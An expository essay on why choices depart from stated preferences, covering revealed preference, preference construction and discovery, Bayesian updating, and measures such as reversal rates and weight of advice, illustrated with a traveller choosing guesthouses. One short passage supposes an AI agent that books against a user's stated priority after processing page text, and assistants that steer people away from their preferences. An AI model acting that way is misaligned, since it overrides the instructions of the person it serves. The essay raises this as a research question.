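# How information at the point of decision shifts choices away from stated preferences

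## What it means for a choice to depart from a stated preference

People often say what they want and then choose something else. For example, a traveller says that quiet matters most to her and settles on a guesthouse at the end of a farm track. Before paying, she reads reviews of another place, above the harbour, where guests write at length about the view from the breakfast room, and she books that one instead. We can't tell from the booking alone whether she chose well. She may have corrected a hasty plan, or she may find that the fishing boats keep her awake.

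A stated preference is what a person says she wants, or ranks or rates higher, before she makes the choice. The traveller's remark about quiet and her earlier pick of the farm are both stated preferences. The choice is the act itself, which here is her payment. Information at the point of decision is anything someone shows or tells her just before that act, such as reviews, star ratings, the order of a list, other people's choices or an assistant's advice. Preference drift is a shift in choice away from the earlier stated preference after such information. Although "drift" suggests a slow change, the shift can happen quickly, as the traveller's did in ten minutes.

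Economists use "stated preference" more widely. Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train (2019), in *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation*, apply it to any method that collects data by "just asking" people about their tastes, valuations or intended choices, including choices from hypothetical menus. Many economists distrust such answers, particularly about goods without a market price, while marketing researchers routinely rely on them. The traveller's case also involves something she read after stating her preference and before choosing.

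Some of what she saw may have been only a frame, a feature of how someone presents a choice that leaves the options unchanged. List order is the usual example. But the line between frame and information is blurry. If the booking site sorts by guest satisfaction, first place on the list is evidence about the guesthouse. The set of options can also be informative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a visitor who would happily stay at a friend's house for tea, but who leaves in a hurry when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Tea is still available and tastes the same, but the visitor has learned something about the friend.

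The traveller's statement that "quiet matters most" can also mislead, because it concerns one attribute and the guesthouse she books has many. Philosophers and some economists therefore separate partial preferences, which concern one aspect of the options, from total preferences, which concern the options all things considered. One common way to get from partial to total preferences is to score each option on each attribute, multiply each score by a weight (how much that attribute counts in the overall judgement) and add the results. Suppose she gives the farm 9 for quiet and 2 for view, and the harbour 6 for quiet and 9 for view. With a weight of 0.8 on quiet and 0.2 on view, the farm wins by 7.6 to 6.6. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the harbour wins by 7.2 to 6.2, even though quiet still matters most to her. The two tie when the weight on quiet is 0.7.

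So her booking can contradict her earlier ranking of the two guesthouses without contradicting what she said about quiet. Comparing people's choices with their general statements of value gives weaker evidence of a departure than comparing them with an earlier ranking of the same options. The arithmetic also depends on a good view being worth as much in a noisy room as in a silent one, which it may not be.

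### Revealed preference

Economists also treat people's choices as evidence of what they want. In the standard account, a person reveals a preference for one option over another by choosing it when both are available. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but this behaviourist reading of the theory still has defenders.

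On that reading there is little gap to explain. The traveller counts as preferring the harbour because she booked it, and her remark about quiet is one more piece of behaviour. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the opposite view, that preferences are as real as electrons and other unobservable things in physics. Asking whether someone acted against her own preference requires something like this view. A behaviourist can still ask why two pieces of the same person's behaviour disagree, and can use most of the same data to find out.

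Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences, which make sense of a person's observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. Economists nearly always treat the two as identical when they give policy advice, and they are often right to do so. A child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, for example, has shown a preference that deserves respect. But a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares may have shown mainly that she misunderstands the risk. A stated preference can also differ from the normative one, since the traveller could be as wrong about her interests when she says what she wants as when she pays.

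### Four explanations of the gap

Her booking probably differed from her remark for one or more of four reasons. Her remark may not have reflected her preference accurately, she may have learned a new fact, how much she cares about the view may have changed, or friction, pressure or inattention may have determined her choice.

The difference between her stated preference and her choice may be noise, because she may never have had much of a preference between the farm and the harbour. Some formal models of preference include a threshold for this, so that a person prefers A to B only if the utility of A exceeds that of B by more than δ, the smallest difference she can notice. If the two places lie within δ of each other, she will still give an answer when a friend asks, but she might give a different one on another day. *ODIN* (2025), which describes software that recommends database queries,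 gives the example of a user who by "total sales" usually means gross sales and occasionally net sales. This user's preference is weak, but it stays the same throughout.

If noise explains the change, the traveller's statement was only mildly wrong, because she reported a near-tie as a ranking. The reviews had no effect, and her booking is no better a guide to her real preference than her statement was. Researchers check for noise with a retest control, a group that answers twice with no new information in between. Beshears and colleagues argue that complexity adds noise to choices because people misjudge what complicated options are worth, so noise probably affects choices between pension plans more than choices between ice creams. On a more radical view, called preference construction, people form many of their preferences while choosing. If that is right, she had no settled ranking to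 report, so her statement can't be called wrong.

Learning a fact is the most respectable explanation. Suppose one review mentions that the harbour bar has closed and the nights are now silent. Her quiet score for the harbour rises from 6 to 8, and at her original weights of 0.8 and 0.2 the harbour now wins by 8.2 to 7.6. She values exactly what she valued before. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey modelled such cases with conditional preferences: she already preferred the harbour on the condition that it was silent, and on accepting the condition she simply prefers the harbour. Her earlier statement was right given what she knew, and is now out of date. The reviewer might of course be lying. Then she has reasoned properly to a bad booking. (How far she ought to move on a stranger's word is a question for Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence.)

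Praise for the view fits this explanation less easily. If she really gave the view a weight of only 0.2, even a perfect 10 for it would raise the harbour's score only to 6.8, below the farm's 7.6, so nothing she learned about the view could explain her booking. If her weight on quiet was instead 0.65 and she had guessed the view at 3, discovering that it deserved a 9 would have been enough. An observer who sees only the booking cannot tell which case applies to her.

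That leaves the possibility that the reviews changed how much the view counts. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, give this idea a precise form. They treat each option as a point with a location on several dimensions, only some of which are "motivationally salient", meaning that they play a role in shaping the person's preferences. A casual wine drinker may know that wines differ in acidity and not care. Dietrich and List impose two conditions. A person is indifferent between options that match on every salient dimension; and when further dimensions become salient, they can change her preference between two options only if the options differ on at least one of them. From these conditions, given at least three dimensions that can matter to the person, they prove that her utility for an option x is a sum over the set S of salient dimensions:

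u_S(x) = Σ v_j(x_j), for each dimension j in S

Here v_j(x_j) is the value she assigns to the option's location on dimension j. Those values stay fixed and only S changes. If only quiet is salient, the farm beats the harbour by 9 to 6. Once the view is salient too, the harbour wins by 15 to 11, and her beliefs about the two places need not have changed. In this model a dimension either counts fully or not at all. A looser version would let a dimension's weight vary, for example from 0.8 to 0.6, which better fits a traveller who presumably cared a little about views all along.

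People have long argued over whether this is really distinct from learning. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker claimed in 1977 that even addiction and fashion could be explained by stable preferences combined with changes in prices, income and information. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* sorts the possible replies by what they allow to vary: only the person's information, her prior beliefs as well, or her basic desires too. Dietrich and List object that salience can be lost as well as gained. Someone who grows rich may stop caring about features of a policy that matter to the poor, while remembering every fact about poverty. That seems a good objection, though a defender of fixed tastes can nearly always point to something the person might have learned. The traveller, for example, may have learned from the reviews how much she enjoys a view. This is preference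 discovery, the idea that people have preferences but find them out only through effort, experience or investigation. But being able to describe a change this way doesn't show that the description is true.

If her weights changed, her statement was accurate when she made it but no longer describes her. Whether it is permanently outdated depends on how long the new weights last. If she stops thinking about the view by the weekend and quiet again has a weight of 0.8, it would be fairer to say that for one evening the reviews overrode her preference.

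In the last explanation, her judgement of the two guesthouses does not change. Perhaps the farm takes bookings only by telephone, or the harbour's page showed a warning that one room remained. Beshears and colleagues list five conditions under which choices are least likely to match a person's interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices whose drawbacks and benefits come at different times. In passive choice, the plainest of these, people accept defaults that others set, sometimes because they agree with them, but also because they procrastinate or take the default for a recommendation.

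Inattention can also make someone's choice depart from her preferences, even without pressure. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, describe someone who looks only at the first page of search results and picks the best item there, although her favourite is on the second page. An observer who concludes that she prefers what she picked is wrongly assuming that she considered everything. *Revealed Attention* shows that an observer can recover some of her preferences from several choices, though not from one, assuming that removing an option she had not noticed leaves the set of options she considers unchanged. If she picks x, and then picks something else once y is removed from the list, she must have noticed y. She took x anyway when both were available, so she prefers x to y.

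In all these cases, the traveller described her preference accurately, and it hasn't changed. Something overrode it when she chose, but if a friend asked her the next morning which place she liked better, she would still name the farm.

One page of reviews can do several of these things at once. For example, a guest might mention new double glazing and then describe the sunrise for four paragraphs, and the site might display the review under a badge reading "booked nine times today". What the traveller says later is often more informative than the booking. A traveller who learned a fact should keep preferring the harbour until someone corrects that fact, while one whose answers are noisy might give any answer when asked again.

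### Drift over minutes and drift over months

Researchers who build recommender systems, which select or order items for a user, usually from past behaviour, also write about preference drift, but they mean a slower change. *RaSeRec* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for users' preferences changing over time, for instance because their lives change, so that a model trained on old data recommends things they no longer want. *MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) divides each shopper's history into calendar months and computes a drift score from how much the mix of product categories changes between months, how much the shopper's ratings vary, and how many items are new to that shopper.

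These researchers typically have no stated preference to compare with, so they infer one from behaviour and then track how the behaviour changes. With this method, they can mistake a met need for a changed preference. If someone buys a kettle in March and boots in April, her preferences will appear to have drifted, even though she stopped shopping for kettles only because she now owns one.

They also make different assumptions about how preferences change over time. *PEARL* (2026) holds that real drift is typically gradual, with a period of rapid change followed by a stable new state, and treats endless drift at a constant rate as unrealistic. Its simulated users move towards reversed tastes over three rounds of training and then stop changing. This is a modelling assumption, but a plausible one for somebody who has just had a child or taken up climbing.

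The two kinds of drift may be connected. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) assumes that recommendations can change what people want over time, and models users who deliberately ignore some of them to protect their "innate preferences". Many small shifts at the point of decision could in principle add up to a slow change of taste. The usual engineering response makes this harder to see. *ODIN* describes two common remedies for slow drift: keeping only the user's recent feedback, or giving older feedback less and less influence. Either is sensible if the latest behaviour is the best guide to what the user wants, but the traveller's latest booking may not be. A travel site built this way would record the harbour booking as her new taste and show her more views.

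### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Since a single booking fits all four explanations, researchers need a comparison group or a longer record of the same person. By showing reviews, ratings or other people's choices to a random half of their participants, they can test whether the information caused a shift and measure how far it exceeded people's ordinary inconsistency. They learn less about whether the shift lasts. Conversational assistants, AI systems that advise in dialogue while the person makes the choice, can also ask the traveller what she wants and tailor their argument to her answer. Experiments with them therefore raise the further question of whether this tailoring holds her to her stated preference or leads her away from it more effectively than a page of reviews would.

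Records of real sign-ups, university admissions and everyday chatbot use can show how often people with money or years of their lives at stake depart from their stated preferences. These records are usually weaker evidence of why people do so, because in most of them nobody assigned the information at random.

An AI agent makes the choice or purchase itself on a person's instructions, so its choice can depart from her stated preference without her changing her mind. This happens if the traveller tells an agent to put quiet first and it books the harbour after processing the same reviews. Tests of AI agents can show whether the agent followed her instruction, and what kind of text on the page was enough to stop it.

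Finding out whether the farm or the harbour was the better choice for her requires asking her afterwards. Studies of satisfaction do this by testing whether people's earlier statements or later choices better predict how they feel about the outcome. Even a clear answer would not settle which preference should count in judging her welfare, or whether something she agreed to on Monday still binds her on Friday if she has read the reviews in between, because those questions need argument as well as data.

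## Theory: when new information should change a choice

Whether the traveller was right to switch depends partly on whether the reviews changed her beliefs about the guesthouses or how much weight she gives each of their features. She can use Bayes' rule to work out how to revise her beliefs, but not how much she should care about having a view.

### A switch that the facts justify

Take a new pair of guesthouses, A and B. Before reading anything, the traveller expects A to be worth 7.0 out of 10 to her and B 6.5, so she says she prefers A. She then finds reviews of B that average 8.5. Both her guess and the reviews could be wrong. If the likely errors in each follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule makes her new estimate of B a weighted average:

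new estimate = (σ_s² × μ + σ_p² × s) / (σ_s² + σ_p²)

Here μ is her earlier guess (6.5) and s is the reviews' average (8.5). The variance σ_p² measures how far off her guess is likely to be, and σ_s² does the same for the reviews. *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025) uses this formula to model how people respond to information about vaccines. If the variances are equal, the new estimate is 7.5, halfway between the two numbers, so B now beats A and she should switch. She should switch even if she trusts the reviews less than her own guess, as long as σ_s² is less than three times σ_p².

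Now suppose that the hosts of B pester their guests for good ratings, and that this adds 1.2 points to the average. The corrected average is 7.3, B's value is 6.9, and switching is a mistake, although a blameless one if she had no reason for suspicion. If she does suspect something, she should allow for it in proportion. With probability p that the reviews are inflated, her estimate of B is 7.5 − 0.6p, so she should still book B unless she is more than 83% sure of the inflation. (Other guests' ratings also help her less where tastes differ, as they do over decor, than where tastes agree, as they do over clean sheets.)

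The vaccine model also implies that people who think a source is accurate have more to gain from consulting it and are influenced more when they do. Guests who look for reviews are therefore probably easier to influence than guests who don't, so a study of readers alone would exaggerate the effect on everyone else.

### A switch without any new fact

Suppose instead that the traveller already knows both places well. A scores 8 for quiet and 4 for view, and B scores 5 for quiet and 8 for view. She gives quiet a weight of 0.6 and view a weight of 0.4, so A wins by 6.4 to 6.2. After an evening of reading about B's terrace, she weights the two features equally, and B wins by 6.5 to 6.0, although neither place's scores for quiet and view have changed. The result flips once the weight on quiet drops below about 0.57, so a shift too small for her to notice would be enough.

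The new weights might be better if she had forgotten about views when she first said what she wanted, but they might be worse because guests rarely write much about a quiet night.

Repeating information people already have can cause such shifts. In *Attention, Information, and Persuasion*, Conlon (2024) had participants decide repeatedly whether to "purchase" goods with several attributes, and told some of them, chosen at random, the value of a desirable attribute. Even when they already knew that value, the reminder greatly increased their attention to the attribute, distracted them from the others, and raised average demand. The increase in demand suggests that participants had been leaving the attribute out altogether when they overlooked it. If they had assumed a typical value instead, reminders would have lowered demand about as often as they raised it. Conlon also found that correcting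 people who were too optimistic about an attribute could make them buy more, because the correction drew their attention to it.

An attribute also seems to influence shoppers more when they have to look for it. Kim (2025) found this effect in *Searching for Missing Product Attributes Increases Their Impact on Product Decisions*, and neither the effort of searching nor the later arrival of the information fully explained it. A traveller who has to search a site for the noise level may therefore give it more weight than one who sees it at the top of the page.

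Weights can also change while a person is deciding. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak asked people to choose between two job offers and measured how much they liked each attribute before, during and after the choice. People came to like the attributes of the offer they eventually took more, and those of the rejected offer less. So when the traveller says she booked B because views matter to her, booking B may be partly why they do.

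### Why her bookings cannot separate the two cases

As with the farm and the harbour, a single booking is consistent with either explanation. The view adds its weight times its score to B's total, so raising either number can make B win. At the original weights, learning that B's view deserves a score of 9 would also have made B win, by 6.6 to 6.4.

Her later bookings give only limited evidence of why she chose B. If she keeps picking places with views, her weights may have changed, or she may have learned that the views along this coast are better than she thought. She may also be experimenting. *Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017) models people who are unsure of their own tastes and sometimes choose an option partly to learn what they like. Such a traveller might book B while still expecting to prefer A.

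Economists often estimate preferences by giving people information and watching how their demand changes. *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference* (Conlon, 2025) tested this method in an experiment that set the value of each attribute, so the right answer was known in advance. The method was substantially biased because the information redirected attention as well as changing beliefs. Outside such an experiment, distinguishing a change in attention from a change in beliefs requires evidence other than choices, such as what the traveller believed about B's view before and after she read the reviews.

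### Preference construction

Both calculations started from weights that the traveller already had, but many psychologists doubt that people usually have any. Slovic (1995) argues in *The Construction of Preference* that the evidence mostly supports the view that preferences do not exist until people are asked to state them or make a choice.

Much of that evidence comes from asking people for the same preference in two ways. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino a pair of bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each is worth 9 chips on average. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet set a higher selling price for the riskier one.

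Later experiments traced most of these contradictions to people overpricing the bet with the big prize, probably because a question about money draws attention to the money on offer. When researchers replaced some of the cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and dinners, the rate of contradictions fell from 41% to 24%.

In an experiment on road safety, the weights themselves depended on how the question was asked. When people chose between two programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% of them would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. It is hard to say which result shows how much people value lives against money. Similarly, if the traveller said what she would pay for quiet,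 her answer might imply a different ranking from the one she gave a friend.

This need not mean that people are irrational. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, point out that the usual tests of consistency assume the setting of a choice carries no relevant information, but people facing unfamiliar options may reasonably take hints from it. *The Synthesis of Preference* raises a different objection, that many real-world preferences are inherent or stable and that laboratory experiments may overstate how much people construct their preferences. Most people already know whether they like coffee, for example, even if few have a settled view about casino bets.

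Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take a middle position. They argue that people construct preferences when a kind of product is new to them, and that these preferences settle with experience, particularly of hard trade-offs. A first-time parent, for example, doesn't know how much a pushchair's weight should matter until they have carried a heavy one up the stairs.

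Hoeffler and Ariely wanted participants with no existing preferences, so they used unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the number of points participants earned for listening. Each of the 84 students first did one of four things: read descriptions of the sounds, read descriptions and heard the sounds, made easy choices in which one sound was plainly better, or made hard choices that involved trade-offs. Everyone then made 45 further choices and finally rated the sounds. A choice counted as a violation if the student later rated the chosen sound below the rejected one.

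Violations fell significantly over the 45 choices in every group except the one that started with hard choices, which fits the idea that hard choices settled those students' preferences early. But the groups' total violations did not differ significantly in the planned comparisons, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Confidence differed more clearly. Students who started with easy choices expressed stronger preferences than those who started with hard ones, although they were, if anything, less consistent.

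In another of their experiments, 39 students made 12 choices among microwave ovens, three at a time, and then rated all the ovens. The share of choices that contradicted their ratings fell from 60% in the first six to 49% in the last six. Choosing at random would give about 67%. Some of the improvement could have come from the later choices being closer in time to the ratings, rather than from practice.

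Nobody knows how long a constructed preference usually lasts. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* cites one experiment in which such preferences lasted for years and another, by Simon and colleagues (2008), in which they faded within minutes.

### Preference discovery

In 1979 the economists Charles Plott and David Grether ran experiments meant to discredit the casino result as a problem for economics. They checked thirteen possible flaws, including the chance that people behave oddly when the experimenters are psychologists, and still found the contradictions.

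Plott later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), which accepts such results while keeping stable preferences. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, summarises the hypothesis as the view that each person has coherent preferences, but unfamiliar decisions do not necessarily reveal them. With enough incentive and practice, people arrive at considered choices that do. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, explain that, under this hypothesis, anomalies in surveys are errors in what people state and do not refute the standard theory of preference.

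The evidence for Plott's hypothesis is mixed. Two teams of economists eventually eliminated the casino contradictions in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. That supports Plott, though people might learn to avoid a penalty without learning anything about their tastes. Sugden and his co-workers tested the hypothesis on other departures from expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, and found that these often persisted after repeated practice for real money.

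The psychologist Daniel Kahneman criticized Plott for keeping the rational model wherever it worked and using psychology only to explain the exceptions. He compared this to a science of vision that explains illusions but treats accurate sight as needing no explanation. People overestimate distances in fog, for example, because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge correctly on a clear day.

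People can also stop discovering their tastes too early. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, model people who learn their tastes only by trying things. Trying something new means giving up something they already like, so they never learn some of their tastes, particularly for things that are rare, expensive or unappealing at first sight. Poorer and less patient people learn less. Choices eventually settle, but not always on what the person would like best.

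Most of the errors that remain are underestimates, because someone who expects too much of a dish will order it and find out, while someone who expects too little never orders it. Delaney and colleagues predict that people's views of untried things become more pessimistic, relative to the truth, over time. *Preference discovery* (2025) reports an online experiment with made-up goods in which participants learned most but not all of the values the experimenters had assigned. They changed their minds mainly in the early rounds and tried fewer new goods as the experiment continued. Anything that makes it easier to investigate one option first, as an early university offer may, could therefore affect what a person ends up wanting.

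### What a platform lets people learn

People don't choose all of their experiences. In *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it*, Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) model a consumer whose tastes are fixed but unknown to her. A provider, such as a streaming service or a shop, decides which bundles she experiences. A bundle can be several products or one product with several features, such as a guesthouse with some quiet and some view.

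After each experience she compares how much she enjoyed it with how much she expected to, and revises her estimates of her own tastes:

new estimates = old estimates + ω × surprise

The surprise is the enjoyment she had minus the enjoyment she expected. The numbers in the list ω, one for each feature, determine how she divides the credit or blame for the surprise among the features. They depend on which features she has met together in the past. The rule is equivalent to Bayesian updating with bell-curve errors, so it is the same kind of calculation as the one for the reviews, except that she is now learning about herself.

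Suppose the traveller believes that her weights are 0.6 on quiet and 0.4 on view, when they are really equal. If she stays at a place that scores 7 on both, she expects an enjoyment of 7 and gets 7, apart from chance variation. Overrating quiet and underrating the view cancel out, so she learns nothing about either mistake, and on average a hundred such stays would teach her no more. A night at B would teach her something, because she expects 6.2 and gets 6.5. But she still has to work out why she enjoyed it more than she expected, and she may credit the quiet as well as the view, which would make her overrate quiet even more.

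A provider that knew a customer's errors about individual features could exploit them by offering only bundles in which the errors cancel out, and so keep selling to her without ever correcting her. She would learn fastest if she could experience each feature separately and equally often, which is easier with songs than with guesthouses.

Most providers don't know their customers' true tastes, but Della Lena and colleagues prove that a provider can still slow or speed customers' learning if it has a record of which items each customer has experienced together. Suppose a listener has a sequence of four songs and has heard each song once alone and each neighbouring pair once together. If she hears the first song again and enjoys it one point more than she expected, she raises her estimate of it by 0.38. She also lowers her estimate of the second song by 0.15, because she now attributes more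 of her enjoyment of that pair to the first. Her estimate of the third song then rises by 0.06 and her estimate of the fourth falls by 0.03, although she has heard neither of them again.

This listener knows more about some combinations of the songs than about others. The model's measure of this imbalance is the ratio of her information about the best-known combination to her information about the worst-known one, which here is 4.4. Playing her more of the usual mixture, which favours the two middle songs that she has most often heard with others, raises the ratio to 5.4. This is popularity bias, the most effective way to slow her learning without knowing her tastes. An unusual mixture, with more of the second and fourth songs and less of the first and third, lowers the ratio to 2.8. Recommender systems that favour popular items may therefore slow people's learning about their own tastes,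 even if nobody designed them to.

Providers will not always want to slow it. In the model, a provider that knows little about its customers does best by offering popular bundles if it expects customers to be disappointed, and pattern-breaking bundles if it expects them to be pleased.

The model is theoretical, and Della Lena and colleagues apply it to 680 films only to illustrate how it works, treating actors as the features and box-office takings as a measure of the audience's enjoyment. They also assume that the consumer divides credit among features as well as a statistician would. Still, the model weakens one of the main arguments for preference construction, because a person who is slowly discovering her preferences would seem to be making them up. If she learns rationally from experiences that combine several features, she will also give shifting and inconsistent valuations, and will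 value a thing differently depending on what came with it.

### How far to trust an early statement

If the traveller knows her own tastes and lacks only facts, new information makes her ranking of the guesthouses outdated but leaves her tastes unchanged. We can predict her new choice by keeping the weight she gives each feature and updating the guesthouses' scores.

On the construction view, the reliability of her remark depends on whether she has faced the trade-off before. Her answer should hold if she has given up a view for a quiet room several times. If this is her first trip, a differently worded question might have produced a different answer. Her confidence is little help in judging reliability, since the most confident students in Hoeffler and Ariely's study were just those who had started with easy choices.

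Discovery theorists would treat an early statement as a rough estimate of what she would want if she knew her own tastes, which some philosophers take as the standard for her welfare. The estimate should improve as she tries things. Her dislikes are more suspect than her likes, at least when she has never tried the thing she dislikes. If Della Lena and colleagues are right, the variety of her experience also matters more than the amount. She would learn more about how much she values quiet relative to a view from ten stays, some in noisy places with views and others in quiet places without, than from a hundred in places that had both.

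The theories disagree most about people with long and varied experience. Plott's hypothesis implies that such people should rank options the same way whether they choose, rate or name a price. If they instead construct their preferences afresh each time, the form of the question should still affect their ranking.

The theories also differ over what reading reviews can do. Reviews can tell the traveller that B has a fine view, and if preferences are constructed, they can also help form her preference for it. But in models where people learn their tastes only by experience, she cannot find out how much she enjoys a view by reading about one. If she gives the view more weight before she has stayed anywhere with one, the change does not come from discovering her tastes.

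## How the shift is measured, and what can be mistaken for it

Nobody can observe what the traveller would have booked if she had never seen the reviews. Researchers therefore compare groups of people, and their results depend heavily on what they count.

### Reversals

The simplest design has people choose between the same two options twice. One group sees reviews before the second choice, and a retest control sees nothing new. The reversal rate is the share of people whose second choice contradicts their first, and the obvious estimate of the reviews' effect is:

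effect = reversal rate with information − reversal rate in the retest control

The control matters because people often contradict themselves even when nothing has influenced them. Suppose each guest is asked twice and picks guesthouse A with probability 0.75 each time. Her choices conflict if she picks A and then B (0.75 × 0.25) or B and then A (0.25 × 0.75), so 37.5% of all pairs would conflict.

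Now suppose reviews of B cut the probability of picking A the second time to 0.60. Conflicts rise to 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60, or 45%. Subtracting the control rate gives an effect of 7.5 percentage points, half the real shift of 15.

| First choice | Reverse without reviews | Reverse after reviews of B |
|---|---|---|
| A (75% of guests) | 25% | 40% |
| B (25% of guests) | 75% | 60% |
| All guests | 37.5% | 45% |

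The total is too low because the reviews cause some reversals and prevent others. Most guests who happened to pick B the first time would have gone back to A, and the reviews keep some of them at B. If p is the usual probability of picking A and the reviews lower it by d, total reversals rise by only d × (2p − 1). At p = 0.5, they don't rise at all, whatever the value of d.

Among guests who first chose A, a reversal always means picking B, so reversals can't cancel each other out and the rate rises by the full 15 points. The comparison is also fair because the reviews appeared after everyone had made their first choice, so they can't have affected who counts as having chosen A.

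Real guests differ from one another, which changes what the figure means. If three-quarters of them always wanted A and the rest always wanted B, nobody in the control group would reverse. Reviews that cut A's share from 75% to 60% would then have moved 15 of every 75 people who first chose A, or 20%. The 20% is correct for those people, but the shift among all guests is 15 percentage points, so both figures are worth reporting.

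Simple subtraction does work when the information always opposes the person's own first choice, as when a salesman argues for whatever the customer has just rejected. The information then pushes those who chose B towards A, which raises their reversal rate from 75% to 90%. The total reaches 52.5%, exactly 15 points above the control.

Noise on this scale occurs in real surveys. In a conjoint survey, people choose between options that differ on several attributes at once, such as job candidates or flats. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight prominent conjoint studies and found that much of the variation in answers was effectively random. Random answers make real differences look smaller. If people give the wrong answer 10% of the time, a true gap of 20 points between two groups will look like 16. King (2025),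 presenting the team's work, recommends adding one repeated question to a survey to measure how reliable the answers are.

### Ratings and prices

Many studies ask for a rating or a willingness to pay, the highest price at which a person would still buy, before and after the information. The measure is again a difference from the control:

shift = (after − before) with information − (after − before) in the control

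If guests who read the reviews raise the price they would pay for the harbour from £90 to £104 a night, and the control group goes from £90 to £93, the shift is the difference between the two increases, £11. Ratings and prices can pick up movements too small to change a booking, so a clear shift in ratings doesn't show that anyone would book differently.

People also use a rating scale differently on different occasions. Someone in a better mood at the second session may rate everything higher, which can look like persuasion. To correct for this, researchers often subtract each person's average for a session from each of their ratings in that session.

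### Weight of advice

Sometimes the information is itself a number, such as an average review score or an assistant's forecast. Researchers can then measure how far a person moves towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

The traveller who guessed that B was worth 6.5, read reviews averaging 8.5 and settled on 7.5 has a weight of advice of 0.5. At 0 she would have ignored the reviews, and at 1 she would have adopted their average. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) calculates the trust a weight implies by dividing the weight by one minus itself, which reverses the Bayesian average from the previous section. A weight of 0.5 gives 1, so she treated the reviews as being as precise as her own guess. A weight of 0.75 would give 3, meaning that she thought them three times as precise.

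The right weight is harder to determine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which concerns computer advice in pathology, gives 0.5 as generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) uses the measure to detect overreliance on analyses by AI. But the formula does not account for the quality of the advice, so a guest who gives a weight of 0.9 to advice from an honest local scores the same as one who gives 0.9 to advice from a host with something to sell.

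The ratio is also unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the reviews average 6.6 and the traveller goes from 6.5 to 6.9, her weight of advice is 4. If they average exactly 6.5, it is undefined. Most researchers cap the value at 1, but *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) set the cap at 5, to keep people whose final confidence went beyond the advice. Averages from studies with different caps aren't strictly comparable. An average of 0.5 could also mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice, or that half the people adopted it and the others ignored it. The 2021 study looked separately at how often people moved and how far they went when they did.

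### Whether stated preferences still predict choices

Researchers can also test how well people's earlier statements predict their choices once they have seen the information. Everyone first ranks or rates the options, and a random half then sees the reviews. The researchers compare how many people in each half choose the option they had placed higher.

Even without new information, the share of choices that match stated preferences falls well short of 100%. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank fifteen art prints and later choose between the two they had ranked seventh and ninth. Only 57 (71%) chose the print they had ranked higher. Half of the students ranked the prints again before choosing, and their choices matched the second ranking 90% of the time and the first 72% of the time. Either the first rankings were noisy or some tastes changed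 during the session.

A simple count also mixes up two effects that a regression can separate:

log-odds of choosing A = βD + γI + δ(D × I)

Here D is how many points higher the person rated A than B, and I is 1 if she saw the reviews and 0 if she didn't. If β is 1.10, then without reviews, people who rated A one point higher choose A 75% of the time, and people who rated B one point higher choose A 25% of the time.

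If the reviews simply favour B, γ is negative. At −0.69, the share choosing A falls to 60% in the first group and 14% in the second. People's statements still predict who will choose A as well as before, once we allow for a general move towards B. If the reviews instead lead people to disregard their earlier ratings, δ is negative. At −0.69, the first group's share again falls to 60%, but the second group's rises to 40%, and statements predict choices less well in both groups. The two cases would look the same in a study that recruited only people who preferred A.

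### Ratings that spread after a choice

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate some items, choose between two that they had rated about equally, and rate everything again. Ratings of the chosen item rose and ratings of the rejected one fell. Psychologists have repeated this result, known as spreading, many times. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something with good features, which people relieve by deciding that it wasn't so good. If that is right, asking people to choose could itself shift their preferences, and a study with two rounds of choice would partly measure the effect of its first round.

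Chen and Risen proved that spreading appears even when nobody's attitudes change, as long as preferences partly guide both ratings and choices, and ratings measure preferences imperfectly.

In a hypothetical group of 100 guests, everyone rates the farm one point above the harbour, but their real preferences differ because the ratings are imprecise. The 70 who choose the farm really prefer it by 1.6 points on average, and the 30 who choose the harbour really prefer it by 0.4, so the group as a whole still prefers the farm by an average of one point. When the guests rate both places again, the average gap widens by 0.6 points among those who chose the farm and moves 1.4 points in the harbour's favour among those who chose the harbour. Across the group, ratings have moved an average of 0.84 points towards the chosen place even though nobody has changed their mind, because the choices reflect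 differences in preference that the first ratings missed.

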